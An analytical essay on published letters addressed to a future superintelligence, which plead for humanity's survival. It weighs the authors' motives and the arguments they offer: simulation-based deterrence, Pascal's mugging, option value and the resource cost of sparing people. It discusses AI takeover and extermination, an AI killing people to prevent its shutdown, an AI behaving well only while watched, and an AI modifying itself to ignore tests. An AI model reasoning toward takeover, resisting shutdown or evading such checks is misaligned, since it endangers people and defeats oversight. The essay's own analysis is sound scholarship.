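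Turchin declines to define benevolence, on the grounds that nearly every attempt so far has been flawed. But he gives some hints for an AI that can't work it out. In the world he describes, nobody dies, ageing and illness are curable, nobody suffers unbearably, and nobody rewrites a person's mind against their will. He calls this "the current world without its worst features" and says that it needs no radical changes. Most people would think that abolishing death was a fairly radical change. The description makes sense if he regards death as a defect in the world, and this inference is strong, because the list gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to do anything. (A paperclip maximiser is the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal that it pursues at everyone's expense.)

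He is just as open about his own wish to survive. He says an AI that tried to work out his arguments without reading them would have to model his mind, which would amount to uploading him. "Bingo! This is exactly what I want," he writes. Later he offers to repay the AI in paperclips for his atoms, and asks for indefinite life extension for everyone and for his own resurrection from the data he leaves behind. Near the end he claims to know a secret that would benefit most AIs, but that they can learn only by scanning his brain and running a copy of him.

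His behaviour outside the letter supports this reading. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) describes how he has been collecting as much data about himself as possible, in pursuit of digital immortality. Few people would go to this trouble unless they wanted someone to recreate them, so this wish is about as well supported as any in the letters. Readers also could not have assumed he had it, since the idea of being recreated repels Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten.

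The strangest passage in Turchin's letter is weak evidence that he thinks he is special, though it looks like megalomania. He announces that at least one of a list of statements is true, including that he is the only real player in a simulated world and that his message has a hidden part. He explains that someone selfish could use such claims to manipulate an AI, and that he is making them first to prevent it. His wording is also careful, since a hidden part in the message would be enough to make the announcement true.

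When Turchin posted the 2017 version, a critic objected that he had revealed a strong motive to argue against extermination whether or not his arguments were true. Turchin did not deny that he wanted to live, but replied that this made some of his offers more credible. He argued that if he promises ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep the promise. I don't think this works, because once he is safe, the wish to live no longer gives him a reason to hand over the paperclips. He describes the same problem in the 2021 version, with a hitchhiker stranded in a desert who promises to pay a driver on reaching town.

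### What the authors would settle for

If an AI has to kill humanity, Turchin recommends that it do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them and keeping the data. He also asks it to wait as long as possible and to leave humanity a very small chance of survival that depends on a random quantum event. He argues that the AI may later find new uses for humans, so the request for reversibility could be another appeal to the AI's interests rather than a sign that he wants people brought back. He probably does want to come back himself, since he is already preparing for it, but the request is weaker evidence that he wants this for the rest of humanity.

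At the end of this passage he asks the AI to do the killing "painlessly and instantly if needed". He doesn't say how this would benefit the AI, so the remark, though short, is strong evidence that he cares about suffering as well as survival.

His calculations also show that he wants more than bare survival. He estimates that a space station for all of humanity would use less than a hundred-billionth of the solar system's easily available matter. But he asks the AI to devote about a millionth of its resources to benevolence, which he points out is 100,000 times more. The exact figure is weak evidence of what he wants, because elsewhere he asks for a thousandth, and any small fraction would support his argument.

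The 2023 Appeal includes several fallbacks. Miller and his co-authors write that an AI determined to kill people should first make sure it can bring them back, and should discuss the matter with them at length before deciding. They also suggest giving humans a few more centuries to find ways of being useful, and keeping them in a state "no worse than we currently live in".

In that last phrase, the four authors ask for much less than Turchin does. This is weak evidence that they are fairly happy with the world as it is, because they use the phrase while arguing that keeping humans would take few resources, and a modest request helps that argument. In the closing lines, they ask the AI to think of reasons to help humanity "survive and thrive", which suggests they would like more if they could get it.

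They offer to keep producing training data and to build machines that search for ways humans could be valuable. They also promise to be kind to any well-behaved superintelligence that turns out to be in a simulation they can influence, though they admit they can't guarantee others will do the same. These offers mostly show what they think an AI might want. The admission is better evidence about the authors because it makes the promise less attractive. It suggests they want to avoid overstating what they can deliver.

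As a fallback, the authors ask for a discussion. If an AI is going to kill them, they write, they would "gain significant utility" from arguing with it first, even if the arguments turned out to be futile. They add that the existence of their text is some evidence of this. Writing fifteen sections does show that they want a hearing, but it is less clear whether they want one for its own sake. A long discussion would keep them alive while it lasted, so they may want the extra time.

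They also suggest that an AI that thinks it shares human values but wants to exterminate people may have "dropped a negative sign somewhere". This could show a fear that one small mistake would turn a well-meaning machine into a murderous one. But the suggestion is also a clever way to make an AI doubt itself, so it is weak evidence of what worries the authors most.

One commenter on the Appeal worried that its arguments, if they worked, might persuade an AI to keep humans in existence without giving them lives worth living. The phrase "no worse than we currently live in" would rule that out, but it comes near the end, and the Appeal says little more about it.

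### What Chakrabarti changed

Two letters written from scratch can differ for many reasons, including how much time their authors had. Chakrabarti (2025) started from the text of the 2023 Appeal, so the differences between them are easier to interpret. Chakrabarti's changes are stronger evidence than the passages copied unchanged, because Chakrabarti had to decide to make them. An unchanged passage is weak evidence, since Chakrabarti may have agreed with it or simply had no reason to edit it.

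| Subject | The 2023 Appeal | Chakrabarti's *Epistle* | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Spare humanity | Spare humanity and the ecological conditions it needs | Strong: concern for ecosystems. Weak: concern for their own sake |
| What the AI must not do | Exterminate humans | Kill or enslave them, greatly increase their suffering, or ruin their environment | Strong: survival alone is not enough |
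| Last resort | Be able to bring humans back | Be able to restore the Earth to its earlier state | Weak: may just follow from the new opening |
| The wish to live | Humans strongly value their survival | The wish is a bias, and the letter may be an example of it | Strong: doubt about the plea itself |
| Simulation | Killing humans might end the simulation, and the AI with it | This warning is gone | Weak: readers had complained about threats |

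Chakrabarti's most visible addition is ecosystems. The opening request is to preserve them because humans need them to survive. Later passages mention harm to other animals and describe the Earth as a garden of fragile creatures, as part of an argument that the AI could show it off to aliens. Chakrabarti also set out to make the letter less human-centred than the original, and adding other species is an obvious way to do that. The concern for ecosystems is real enough to have changed the letter, but it is hard to tell how much of it depends on people needing them to survive.

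The passage on bias is stronger evidence. Chakrabarti writes that most humans will do literally anything to stay alive, and that this may have distorted their philosophy. The letter itself might be another symptom. An author who cared only about survival would have cut these lines, because they give the AI an excuse to ignore the rest. But Chakrabarti may have kept them because admitting a weakness makes a writer more believable. That tactic works well when the weakness is small, but it is risky when the weakness is the motive for the whole letter.

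Towards the end, Chakrabarti asks only for "a deferral", perhaps of hundreds of years, and for the AI to consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful people. The stated purpose is to let the "cosmic project of intelligence" continue. Chakrabarti also invites arguments for and against "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term for a scenario in which a kindly AI concludes that it would be better if no more beings capable of suffering came into existence. Inviting that debate suggests that Chakrabarti's wish for humanity to survive is not unconditional.

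These passages suggest that Chakrabarti wants humans to live unless there is a very good reason they shouldn't, and wants to hear that reason. A more cynical reader could point out that a delay of several centuries would outlast everyone now alive, so Chakrabarti gives up nothing personally by asking only for that.

The comparison is limited because two years passed between the letters, and Chakrabarti used the comments on the Appeal as well as its text. One commenter had asked for a version without anything an AI could interpret as a threat or blackmail. Chakrabarti may therefore have left out the warning about the simulation more because of this advice than because of a gentler temperament. The letter still contains other threats, including the idea that hidden programming might harm an AI that turns on humans.

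### Alive as what, and under whom

Chakrabarti's list of what the AI must not do deliberately leaves out controlling the future of the accessible universe. The AI may do this as long as the chance is minimal that it will greatly increase human suffering, enslavement or death, or destroy the ecosystem. oimo-satooka, who asks AI not to keep people as dependents and call that continuation, would strongly object. oimo-satooka fears a kind and capable AI that makes everyone comfortable and takes all the important decisions, so that later generations inherit "an expertly curated cage".

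The letter also contains several less common fears. An AI might read about the hostile tests that people ran on its predecessors and conclude that humans hated it, when they were mostly frightened. A company or state might tell the AI that it owes its loyalty to whoever built it. People might soften their warnings until the danger became hard to see. But oimo-satooka discloses that several AI systems helped to draft, criticise and restructure the text, so these passages are weak evidence of what one person fears.

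The refusal to be ruled is better supported, because it appears in the subtitle and throughout a larger project that includes a proposed constitution for AI. The author, oimo-satooka, also explains removing an earlier argument that an AI without enough experience of its own should not pass irreversible judgment on humanity. The author worried that an AI might take this as a reason to withdraw or even erase itself. This suggests some concern for what becomes of the AI, though the idea for the deletion may also have come from a model.

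Other authors disagree about what has to survive. The person who suggested keeping a plea on your desktop appeals to the AI's empathy and asks for help in developing mind uploading to "safeguard and preserve human consciousness". The plea doesn't mention bodies, perhaps because the writer thinks minds are what matter. But the writer also concedes that supporting humans may seem a burden. Uploaded people would need no food, so the request could be a concession to the AI. It is therefore weak evidence that the writer would choose uploading if ordinary life were also available.

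*A Letter to My (AI) Children* (Roa, 2025), the religious letter that CIRSD published at Easter, takes the opposite view. Roa asks, "Why do you seek eternal life among lifeless machines?" He links mortality with appreciating how precious each moment is. He compares a perfectly efficient society run by AI with a home for the elderly where carers hold the hands of the dying, and he clearly prefers the home. Most of all, he wants AI to learn to love and never to stop loving the people who made it.

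Like his warning about losing touch with divinity, these passages are strong signs of what Roa values. He addresses the question about eternal life to "the technologists", so the letter may be an essay for human readers. That would weaken it as evidence of what he expects from AI, but not of how he thinks people should live. Even he includes a practical argument, warning that if humans find AI cold and indifferent, they will respond with suspicion and eventually violence.

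*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* asks the AI to upgrade human cognition and knowledge as far as it considers safe. Survival doesn't require this, so the request may show a wish to be cleverer. But the writer says the letter appeals to instrumental value and not to morality, and cleverer humans would be more useful to the AI, so the inference is weak without other evidence.

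A 27-year-old AI specialist at a Polish university spent months on *Forget Me Not*, a collection of around forty arguments for preserving humanity permanently and "in a good state". The author asked LessWrong readers which arguments were most likely to persuade a non-human intelligence, so the arguments mostly reflect a guess about what would work. The stated goal of permanent preservation is better evidence of what the author wants, and it goes well beyond Chakrabarti's few hundred years.

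### Hopes for a world without people

In pseudo-code, Byrne asks an AI to remember his message, to pass it on if it likes, and to count both him and itself among conscious beings. He doesn't ask it to spare humanity. He lists the ingredients of the human sender as "carbon, breath, fear_of_nonbeing", gives his age as 41, and estimates that he will die in 36 years, give or take ten. He probably fears death. The list may describe humans in general, but few people put their expected date of death in a letter unless it is on their mind.

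In the last lines, however, he writes that he hopes the biosphere will survive if "h" is no longer present, and an earlier line gives the natural world intrinsic value. He would gain nothing from the biosphere's survival, so this hope is strong evidence that he cares about nature for its own sake. It is less clear what he imagines has happened to people. Earlier in the code "h" stands for the sender, so he could be thinking of his own death or of the end of humanity.

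Grok 3's English version settles the question with the wording "If I'm no longer here". It also has Byrne say that he loves the biosphere, which he doesn't say in the code, and it omits a comment that reads "credo_in_unum_Deum", Latin for "I believe in one God". Including the creed wouldn't persuade anyone, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Byrne also scattered the golden ratio and Fibonacci numbers through the code, so the Latin may be decoration too.

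*Dear AGI* expresses the hope that if humans are gone, the AI will be kinder and more curious than they were. The letter mentions the feel of rough stone and the joy of solving problems, and begs "that someone experiences all its beauty". That "someone" doesn't have to be human, and the plea is close to the worry behind the 2023 Appeal's passage on sentience, that the universe might end up with nobody in it to experience anything.

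But the writer says in a footnote that they were trying to balance clarity and accuracy with "memetic fitness", since a letter that humans like may appear in the training data more often. The rough stone may therefore be there because people enjoy reading about it. The writer's willingness to let another being do the experiencing is better evidence of what they value, because it is less obviously a way to please human readers.

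One commenter on the 2023 Appeal wrote a petition as though humanity were already extinct. The commenter asks future AIs to consider reviving the species, and concedes that extinction may have been necessary from the AIs' point of view. At least for the purposes of the petition, the commenter had given up on persuading an AI not to kill people but still wanted humanity to be revived.

### An argument for culling that hopes for mercy

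The rival Appeal asks an AI to keep only a few thousand captives, recommends sterilising the Earth, and says the only real drawback of captivity is that the captives will be unhappy for a few generations. Read as a straightforward plea, it would show that its writer wants nearly everyone dead.

But the writer also says, "Again, I hope for mercy," and explains that humans have no right to expect it after how they have treated other animals. This hope weakens the argument for a cull, so an author interested only in making that argument would have left it out. Its inclusion is fairly strong evidence that the writer doesn't want the outcome they recommend. However, the writer may be showing reluctance so that a harsh argument sounds more reasonable.

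The anger about animals is easier to interpret. The writer describes live baby turtles sold inside plastic keychains, and male chicks that farms shred because nobody wants to feed them. An AI that cared only about its own safety would have no use for these details, so they are strong evidence that cruelty to animals upsets the writer. The writer still accepts what the letter calls measured use of less intelligent species.

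The writer's other main concern is freedom for AI. Near the end, the writer suggests that humans might avoid the conflict if they didn't try to brainwash or enslave AI. This is advice to people, and "we" means humans throughout the letter. The writer plausibly wants to shame human readers into treating animals and machines better, and uses the cull as a threat. But the writer then calls peaceful coexistence the most far-fetched possibility, so the letter may express despair rather than a strategy. It may also be only an exercise. We can't choose between these readings with much confidence, but all of them fit the text better than a simple wish for extermination.

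### Shared wishes and shared sources

Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who hardly argued. One commenter thought that the 2023 Appeal would be less convincing to an AI than a heartfelt appeal from every human who doesn't want to die, and wrote the first one: "I don't want to die, AI." Another described anxiety about AI so severe that it had required hospital treatment, and thanked the authors because their arguments had helped. The second comment is strong evidence of fear, since the commenter was writing to humans and had nothing to gain from an AI. It also shows that a letter to an AI can comfort a person, whether or not any AI reads it.

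The wish to survive appears in most of the letters, and there is no reason to doubt it. The other common themes are harder to interpret because the authors read one another. Turchin, the 2023 Appeal and Chakrabarti all ask for some way to undo the damage if the AI goes ahead. But Miller and his co-authors cite Turchin for the idea, Chakrabarti worked from their text, and the commenter's petition for revival appeared underneath the Appeal. These requests are therefore weak evidence that people in general care about reversibility, though it is probably important to Turchin.

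Many of the authors also want AI to listen to them. Miller's group asks for a discussion, Chakrabarti for consultation and Byrne for a place in the AI's memory, while oimo-satooka wants to leave a record that some people refused to be ruled. Each of these is reasonable evidence about its author but almost no evidence about anyone else, because people who don't care whether an AI listens to them don't write it letters.

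Most of the authors seem to fear indifference more than hatred. The 2023 Appeal bases its description of an indifferent AI on a line by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chakrabarti repeats. Christianity leads Roa to a similar fear, of a godlike intelligence with no heart. Turchin adds that a Young AI is more likely to kill people because they might switch it off than because it needs their atoms, but neither motive requires hatred. The exceptions are oimo-satooka, who worries that AI might resent how humans tested it, and the rival Appeal, which predicts that AI will retaliate if people try to enslave it.

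This fear comes mainly from how the authors picture AI. Many of them got that picture from the same few books and websites, and would presumably change their minds if they came to expect a different kind of machine. Their disagreements about what should survive are more likely to last. An AI that gave Turchin everything he asked for would abolish death, and Roa would think people had lost something essential. An AI could keep to Chakrabarti's terms while ruling everyone alive, and oimo-satooka would consider that a defeat.

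## Judging the letters' factual claims

The critic who objected to Turchin's motive in 2017 called his arguments "weak evidence at best". Turchin answered that deals and questions, at least, don't depend on his motives. The critic replied that Turchin could choose his questions to manipulate the AI, or offer deals in bad faith. The critic therefore thought it sensible to discount any argument from somebody whose life depends on the conclusion, but Turchin favoured analysing arguments before discounting them.

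Some of the claims in Turchin's letter are testimony, which a reader can only accept on his word. He says he knows a secret that would benefit most AIs. An AI has no way to check this, and he has an obvious reason to say it whether or not it is true, so the claim should count for almost nothing. He also calculates how much material it would take to keep everybody alive in space. That is an argument, and anyone can check it by redoing the multiplication, so his wish to live has no bearing on whether the result is correct.

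An AI can verify only part of a promise. It can confirm that Turchin published an offer, but has to trust him to keep it. Questions make no claims, but the critic's point applies to them too. One section of the Turchin letter lists sixteen "philosophical landmines", such as why anything exists, in the hope that a hostile AI will get stuck trying to solve them. An AI should ask why someone is giving it these questions before spending time on them.

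### What a one-sided list is worth

A reader who checks every step can still go wrong if the author selected evidence for one conclusion and left out the rest. To judge selected evidence, the reader can compare the list with the one the same author would have written if the conclusion were false. If killing humans were the AI's best move, Turchin would still want to live and would have worked just as hard on his list. He also keeps weak arguments on purpose, hoping that at least one will work. He could probably have reached forty arguments either way, so their number is almost no evidence for his conclusion.

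The best argument on the list is more informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's search turns up a strong argument 80 per cent of the time if sparing humans benefits the AI, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Finding a strong argument is then evidence of 4 to 1 that sparing humans benefits the AI, and failing to find one is evidence of 4 to 1 that it doesn't. Turchin says he spent a year thinking. A weak list therefore counts more against the claim when its writer had a strong motive to find better arguments.

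*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* ends by asking the AI to write its own list of reasons to preserve humanity. The AI's reasons would no doubt be better than the paper's, but they would be just as one-sided. A fair test would include asking it for the best reasons to kill people. An argument's appearance in several letters also adds little support when one author copied another, as Chakrabarti did.

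### Adding up forty long shots

Turchin's case for including weak arguments is that their combined probability is not negligible. Suppose that each of the forty has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive, meaning strong enough to settle the matter if nothing equally strong stood on the other side. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one is decisive is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

A one-in-three chance is high for forty arguments that nobody would accept individually, and it comes almost entirely from assuming that they are independent. Suppose all forty share a premise that has a 2 per cent chance of being true, and each argument has an even chance of being decisive if the premise is true. Each argument still has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive, but the chance that at least one is decisive falls to just under 2 per cent. If the arguments fall into four groups of ten, each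 with its own 2 per cent premise, that chance is about 8 per cent.

The arguments in the real letter overlap a good deal in this way. Many require an unseen observer who cares what happens to humans, such as a simulator, a god or an alien. Many also require an AI that acts on remote possibilities. Turchin admits that the letter won't work on an AI designed to ignore reasoning like Pascal's wager. He adds that some of the arguments rest on possibilities that aren't remote, since he puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50 per cent or more.

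A worse problem is that many of the arguments can be reversed to support killing humans. The simulators might be testing whether an AI can deal with a threat, and aliens might distrust an AI that wastes resources on its makers. If there are forty such arguments, each with the same 1 per cent chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is again 33 per cent. There is then a 22 per cent chance that only the case for sparing humans has a decisive argument and the same chance that only the case for killing them does, so the calculation gives the AI no reason to prefer either.

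Another reason for an AI to be wary of long shots is that if it gave in to every small chance of an enormous payoff, anyone could control it by making up a large enough number. This trick is known as Pascal's mugging. Turchin tries it when he claims he can provide infinite utility to an AI that is benevolent and infinite negative utility to one that isn't, but someone else could just as easily publish the opposite claim.

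Turchin replies to the mirror images that killing humanity is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a good reason. Unknown reasons on either side therefore don't cancel out, because they all favour waiting. This is probably the best general argument in the letter, but waiting can be irreversible too if humans switch the AI off in the meantime. Turchin says this risk could be made arbitrarily low, which is plausible for an AI that has already spread beyond Earth, but much less so for the Young AI he is mainly writing to.

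### Is the AI inside a test?

In 2007, Rolf Nelson promised to test a copy of any rogue AI. He had in mind an AI whose only goal is to finish a long calculation, and which would destroy humanity to get more computing power. The copy would have the same goals and observations as the original, and would run until it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. Nelson would let it finish its calculation if it spared humanity, and shut it down if it didn't. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might spare humanity.

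The threat doesn't need to be very believable. In an example on Nelson's blog, which also carries the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an AI that takes over without regard for people gets a payoff of 1, and one that takes over but leaves them reasonable freedom gets 0.999. If the AI has probability p of being the copy, its expected payoff from being ruthless is 1 − p, because a ruthless copy gets nothing. The AI does better by being lenient whenever p is more than 0.001.

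Nelson wrote that neither he nor his reader would ever accept this line of reasoning, and only hoped that an AI might. He also acknowledged that it could fail, for example if the AI destroyed the world before considering the idea, or if its makers had programmed it to believe that its world is real. The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil, and concluded that Dr. Evil should give in, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't give in himself.

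Donald Hobson raised a different objection to Turchin's version. He argued that an AI that cares only about the real world will act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation would matter to it. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage*, came to a similar view. A calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished, but a paperclip maximizer may not count simulated paperclips. Turchin's best reply is that developers may test an AI in a simulation before they release it, and an AI that fails the test will never make any real paperclips.

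The strongest version of the argument replaces the threat with a reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a future humanity that has built a safe superintelligence and runs many simulations of civilisations about to build AI. A simulated AI that takes over gets ten planets in the real universe if, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it commits itself never to harm the humans on Earth. If it fails to do this, it still gets a server to run on. An AI that spares humanity therefore gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. On average it gains, unless its world is more than ten times as likely to be real as to be one of these simulations.

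Early commitment also deals with an AI that behaves well only while it thinks someone may be watching, because the AI will have changed its own code by the time it becomes confident that its world is real.

Humanity might not keep the promise, because by the time payment is due it will be safe in its own history and have nothing to gain. Nelson tried to keep the cost down by promising only about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future resources. Wei Dai, commenting on Matolcsi's article, objected that people today can't bind their later selves. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. But he also admitted that he wanted the commitment because his future self, no longer in danger, might not want to pay.

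This part of the argument is testimony, so the writer's motive is a reason to doubt it. Matolcsi published mainly to show a future AI that people like him intend to compensate it. An AI can't learn that by thinking alone, and Turchin had made much the same point to his critic about Nelson's promise. The testimony does give the AI real information, but it comes from people who are frightened now and would compensate the AI much later.

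Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has raised two other objections. In *Distinguishing test from training*, he argues that it is hard to make a superintelligence unsure of something its makers find obvious. Matolcsi's simulators would be far more advanced than the AI they were testing, so this objection is weaker against them than against present-day developers. Soares also doubts that enough civilisations succeed to compensate all those that fail. If humanity is 75 lucky coin flips away from success, everything the survivors own could hardly secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi thinks the odds are far better. In the comments, Soares eventually conceded a related point, that the simulators' uncertainty about which AIs to simulate need not ruin the deal.

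Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that ruthlessness works. Matolcsi answered that the AI would have to outbid humanity, and that some humans would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while the AI has no reason to value the Earth above any other planet.

Turchin gives a probability of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that the simulation tests its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is about how it treats its creators. Their product is 0.005, which is 5,000 times the millionth of its resources that he wants the AI to use for benevolence. He calls these minimum estimates but doesn't derive the two figures of 0.1. If both were 0.001, the product would be half a millionth and the argument would fail. Nobody knows enough about simulators to say which figures are more accurate. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer,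 Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* even puts the AI in charge of the simulation, with humans inside it.

A reasonable AI could therefore take the claim seriously without thinking it probable. Matolcsi's version withstands most of the objections, but it supports only a conditional claim, that sparing humans benefits the AI if enough civilisations succeed and keep their word.

### Aliens and other AIs as judges

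*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* also warns the AI that others may judge it by how it treated humans. It might meet aliens who evolved as humans did, or a human-friendly AI that has been hiding from it. Killing its creators would make it look like a bad partner, and it would need few resources to keep them alive and look like a good one.

One critic of such letters told Turchin that this argument confuses being nice to humans who have nothing to offer with cooperating with a powerful trading partner, and that an AI could do one without the other. The critic added that an AI would look for the signal that used the fewest resources. If it could prove mathematically, using a fraction of a joule of computing, that it keeps its agreements, it would have no need to preserve anybody.

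Turchin's answer relies on the hitchhiker who promises to pay for a lift. Humans created the AI and can no longer make it return the favour, so its treatment of them shows how it acts when nobody can enforce an obligation. Aliens who might one day be in the same position would want to know that. He also pointed out that the AI can't hide what it did, because nothing can catch up with the radio signals already travelling away from Earth at the speed of light. This answers the critic only in part, because the aliens would learn more from a proof about the AI's present code than from its history, if they could trust the proof.

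The letters' evidence that aliens are nearby is much weaker. Turchin brings up UFO reports, though he hardly believes in alien visitors. Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens may be watching Earth, and infer that they don't object to biological life, since it has survived. But life would also have survived if the aliens never interfere, and such aliens would let an AI do as it liked. Turchin notes that any aliens here clearly don't care about individual human lives, since people are still dying.

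The mirror-image argument is weaker for aliens than for a god. We can easily imagine aliens who would dislike an AI for killing its makers, but it is harder to see why any would punish it for keeping a few of them. The writer who argued for a cull imagines AIs that escaped their own creators and would be the AI's natural allies, but even they would have little reason to mind a small human colony. The possibility of meeting aliens therefore probably does favour sparing some humans, though nobody can estimate how strongly. It gives the AI much less reason to leave people their planet or their freedom.

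The Appeal extends the same reasoning to AIs that the first AI builds. The speed of light limits the first AI's control over distant machines, which may drift towards other goals. The Appeal suggests that if the first AI spares its creators, its own creations may spare it. But an example is a poor substitute for good design, and a machine whose goals had drifted might not care that the first AI had spared its creators.

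### Keeping humans for later

Miller and his co-authors tell the AI that it will learn much more than it knows now and may then find a use for humans. They say that bringing humans back could cost more than keeping them, but they give no figures for either cost. Their argument relies on what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later.

One commenter on the Appeal answered as a squiggle maximizer, a close relative of the paperclip maximizer. It said it would keep humans around while it was unsure whether they were useful, but warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long." Soares similarly argues that a capable enough AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are kept mostly because some people like them.

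Turchin wants the AI to postpone anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself and has explored the whole universe. That would give humanity a very long time. But keeping an option open becomes less valuable as uncertainty falls, and an AI may understand humans completely long before it finishes exploring.

The argument also doesn't require eight billion people. The writer who argued for a cull points out that nobody needs a billion three-toed sloths to conserve the species, and thinks a few thousand humans would be enough. Turchin himself estimates that the information about humanity would fit into several milligrams of advanced computing material. On that estimate, an AI could scan everyone, kill them, and still have most of the option.

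His partial reply is that nobody knows what a scan would miss. If the AI has no experiences itself, it can't be sure that it has copied consciousness, so it should keep some biological humans as well. This is a sensible precaution, and an AI with almost any goal would have some reason to take it. But it protects only a sample of humanity, and the letter writers, most of whom would be left out, want much more than that.

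### What sparing people would cost

Turchin's calculation starts with the International Space Station, which by his figures weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons each. He assumes that an AI could support each person with 10 tons, which comes to about 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and it makes up only about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner solar system. This is how he gets his figure of less than a hundred-billionth of that material.

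The arithmetic is right for a space station, but it doesn't cover preserving the Earth. Turchin concedes that, for an AI in its early stages, preserving the whole planet would take more resources than any other option. If the AI rushes to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery that captures the Sun's energy, he writes that "the Earth as a planet is doomed". He hopes it will mine asteroids instead, because the Earth's gravity means that lifting material into space takes a lot of energy.

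Soares objects that matter is the wrong measure, because plants and animals contain energy that an AI could burn to speed up its early growth. The expansion of the universe is constantly carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that grew faster at the start could reach more of them. An AI that enclosed the Sun would also freeze the Earth, even if it didn't need anybody's atoms.

Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay would lose us about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi estimates that the loss would be at most one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are expanding towards us.

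| What the AI gives up | Size | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Material for a space station for everyone | Less than 1 in 100 billion | Easily available matter in the inner solar system |
| One year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | The reachable universe |
| One year's delay, with alien rivals | At most 1 in 100 million | The reachable universe |
| What Turchin asks for | 1 in 1 million | All the AI's resources |

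Even one year's delay would lose the AI vastly more resources than the space station would use, because the reachable universe is so much larger than the solar system, so Soares is right that delay would be the AI's main loss. But giving up a millionth of its resources would allow a delay of 5,000 years on Ord's figure, or 100 years with alien rivals. Soares roughly estimates that burning a square metre of living things yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked this for years. If leaving them alone delayed the AI by ten days, that would be a small fraction of either period. The Earth also catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it in the Dyson sphere would lose the AI little energy.

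Turchin's conclusion that an AI would give up little by sparing people therefore holds, at least for an AI that can build elsewhere. But Soares is describing an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and such an AI has no reason to give up even a trillionth of its resources for nothing. How little the AI would give up matters only if one of the other arguments is right that it would get something in return.

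Danger is a more serious concern than energy. Turchin estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a Young AI than going without human atoms. He argues that killing people is a bad way to prevent a shutdown, because an attack would provoke resistance and the AI needs humans to run the power stations. Once it no longer needs humans, he argues, it will be too well protected for their weapons to matter.

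That may be true of human weapons, but Soares thinks a second superintelligence would be a greater threat to the AI. People who have built one could build another, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all closely enough to prevent it. Matolcsi allows for this by letting the AI stop further dangerous AI projects. Turchin's estimate doesn't include the resources needed for that supervision, which would be greatest in the early period, when he thinks the AI is most dangerous.

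### When a bluff comes to light

Turchin admits that several of his claims are bluffs. He proposes announcing that developers will test every AI inside two or three nested simulations, then adds that nobody needs to build the simulations because a public statement is enough. An AI that reads the announcement will also read this explanation. Miller and his co-authors are more careful with a similar warning. They tell the AI that it may contain hidden code to punish it for harming humans, but that they haven't put any there themselves. Their warning is less frightening, but it contains no bluff for the AI to discover.

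Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that an AI begins 90 per cent sure that an author is honest. Honest authors bluff in 1 per cent of their letters, and manipulative authors bluff in half of theirs. After finding one bluff, the AI should be only about 15 per cent sure that the author is honest. The author's other testimony, including any promise to repay the AI later, loses most of its value, though arguments that the AI can check are as good as before. A writer who wants to make deals therefore has the most to lose by bluffing.

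A future AI may not bother to check the letters' claims. Turchin points out that evaluating all of his would take a lot of computing, and suggests that the AI save the effort by sparing humanity. It could also save the effort by ignoring the letter. When a critic warned him about setting off an AI's "bullshit detector", he replied that a full-blown paperclip maximizer would mean humanity was already doomed, so there was nothing to lose. That is reasonable if the AI has already made up its mind, but Turchin is writing mainly to a Young AI that hasn't, and he could still lose its trust.

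A sincere threat can also backfire. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Nelson's proposal said he would tell a simulator who threatened him with torture, "Bring on the torture!" Another suggested that a rogue AI could modify itself so that it couldn't understand such threats, before it looked at the outside world. This modification doesn't always help the AI. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it destroys humanity in the real world, and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the simulators punish it whether or not it understands the threat, it should modify itself only if it is at least 96 per cent sure that it isn't in a simulation. Matolcsi tries to avoid the problem by making the AI better off in every simulation than if nobody had created it.

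None of this makes the author's wish less credible. Someone who didn't care whether humanity survived would have little reason to invent a secret or threaten a superintelligence. If an AI scanned Turchin's brain and found no secret, it would know he had lied, but it would still have good evidence that he wanted to live.

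## Judging the letters' moral claims

A plea for survival usually combines three claims: that people want to live, that their wanting to live gives the AI a reason to let them, and that their asking gives it a further reason. Hardly anyone doubts the first, but an AI could be certain that Turchin wants to live and still ask why it should care. The other two are moral claims, and either could be false while the other is true.

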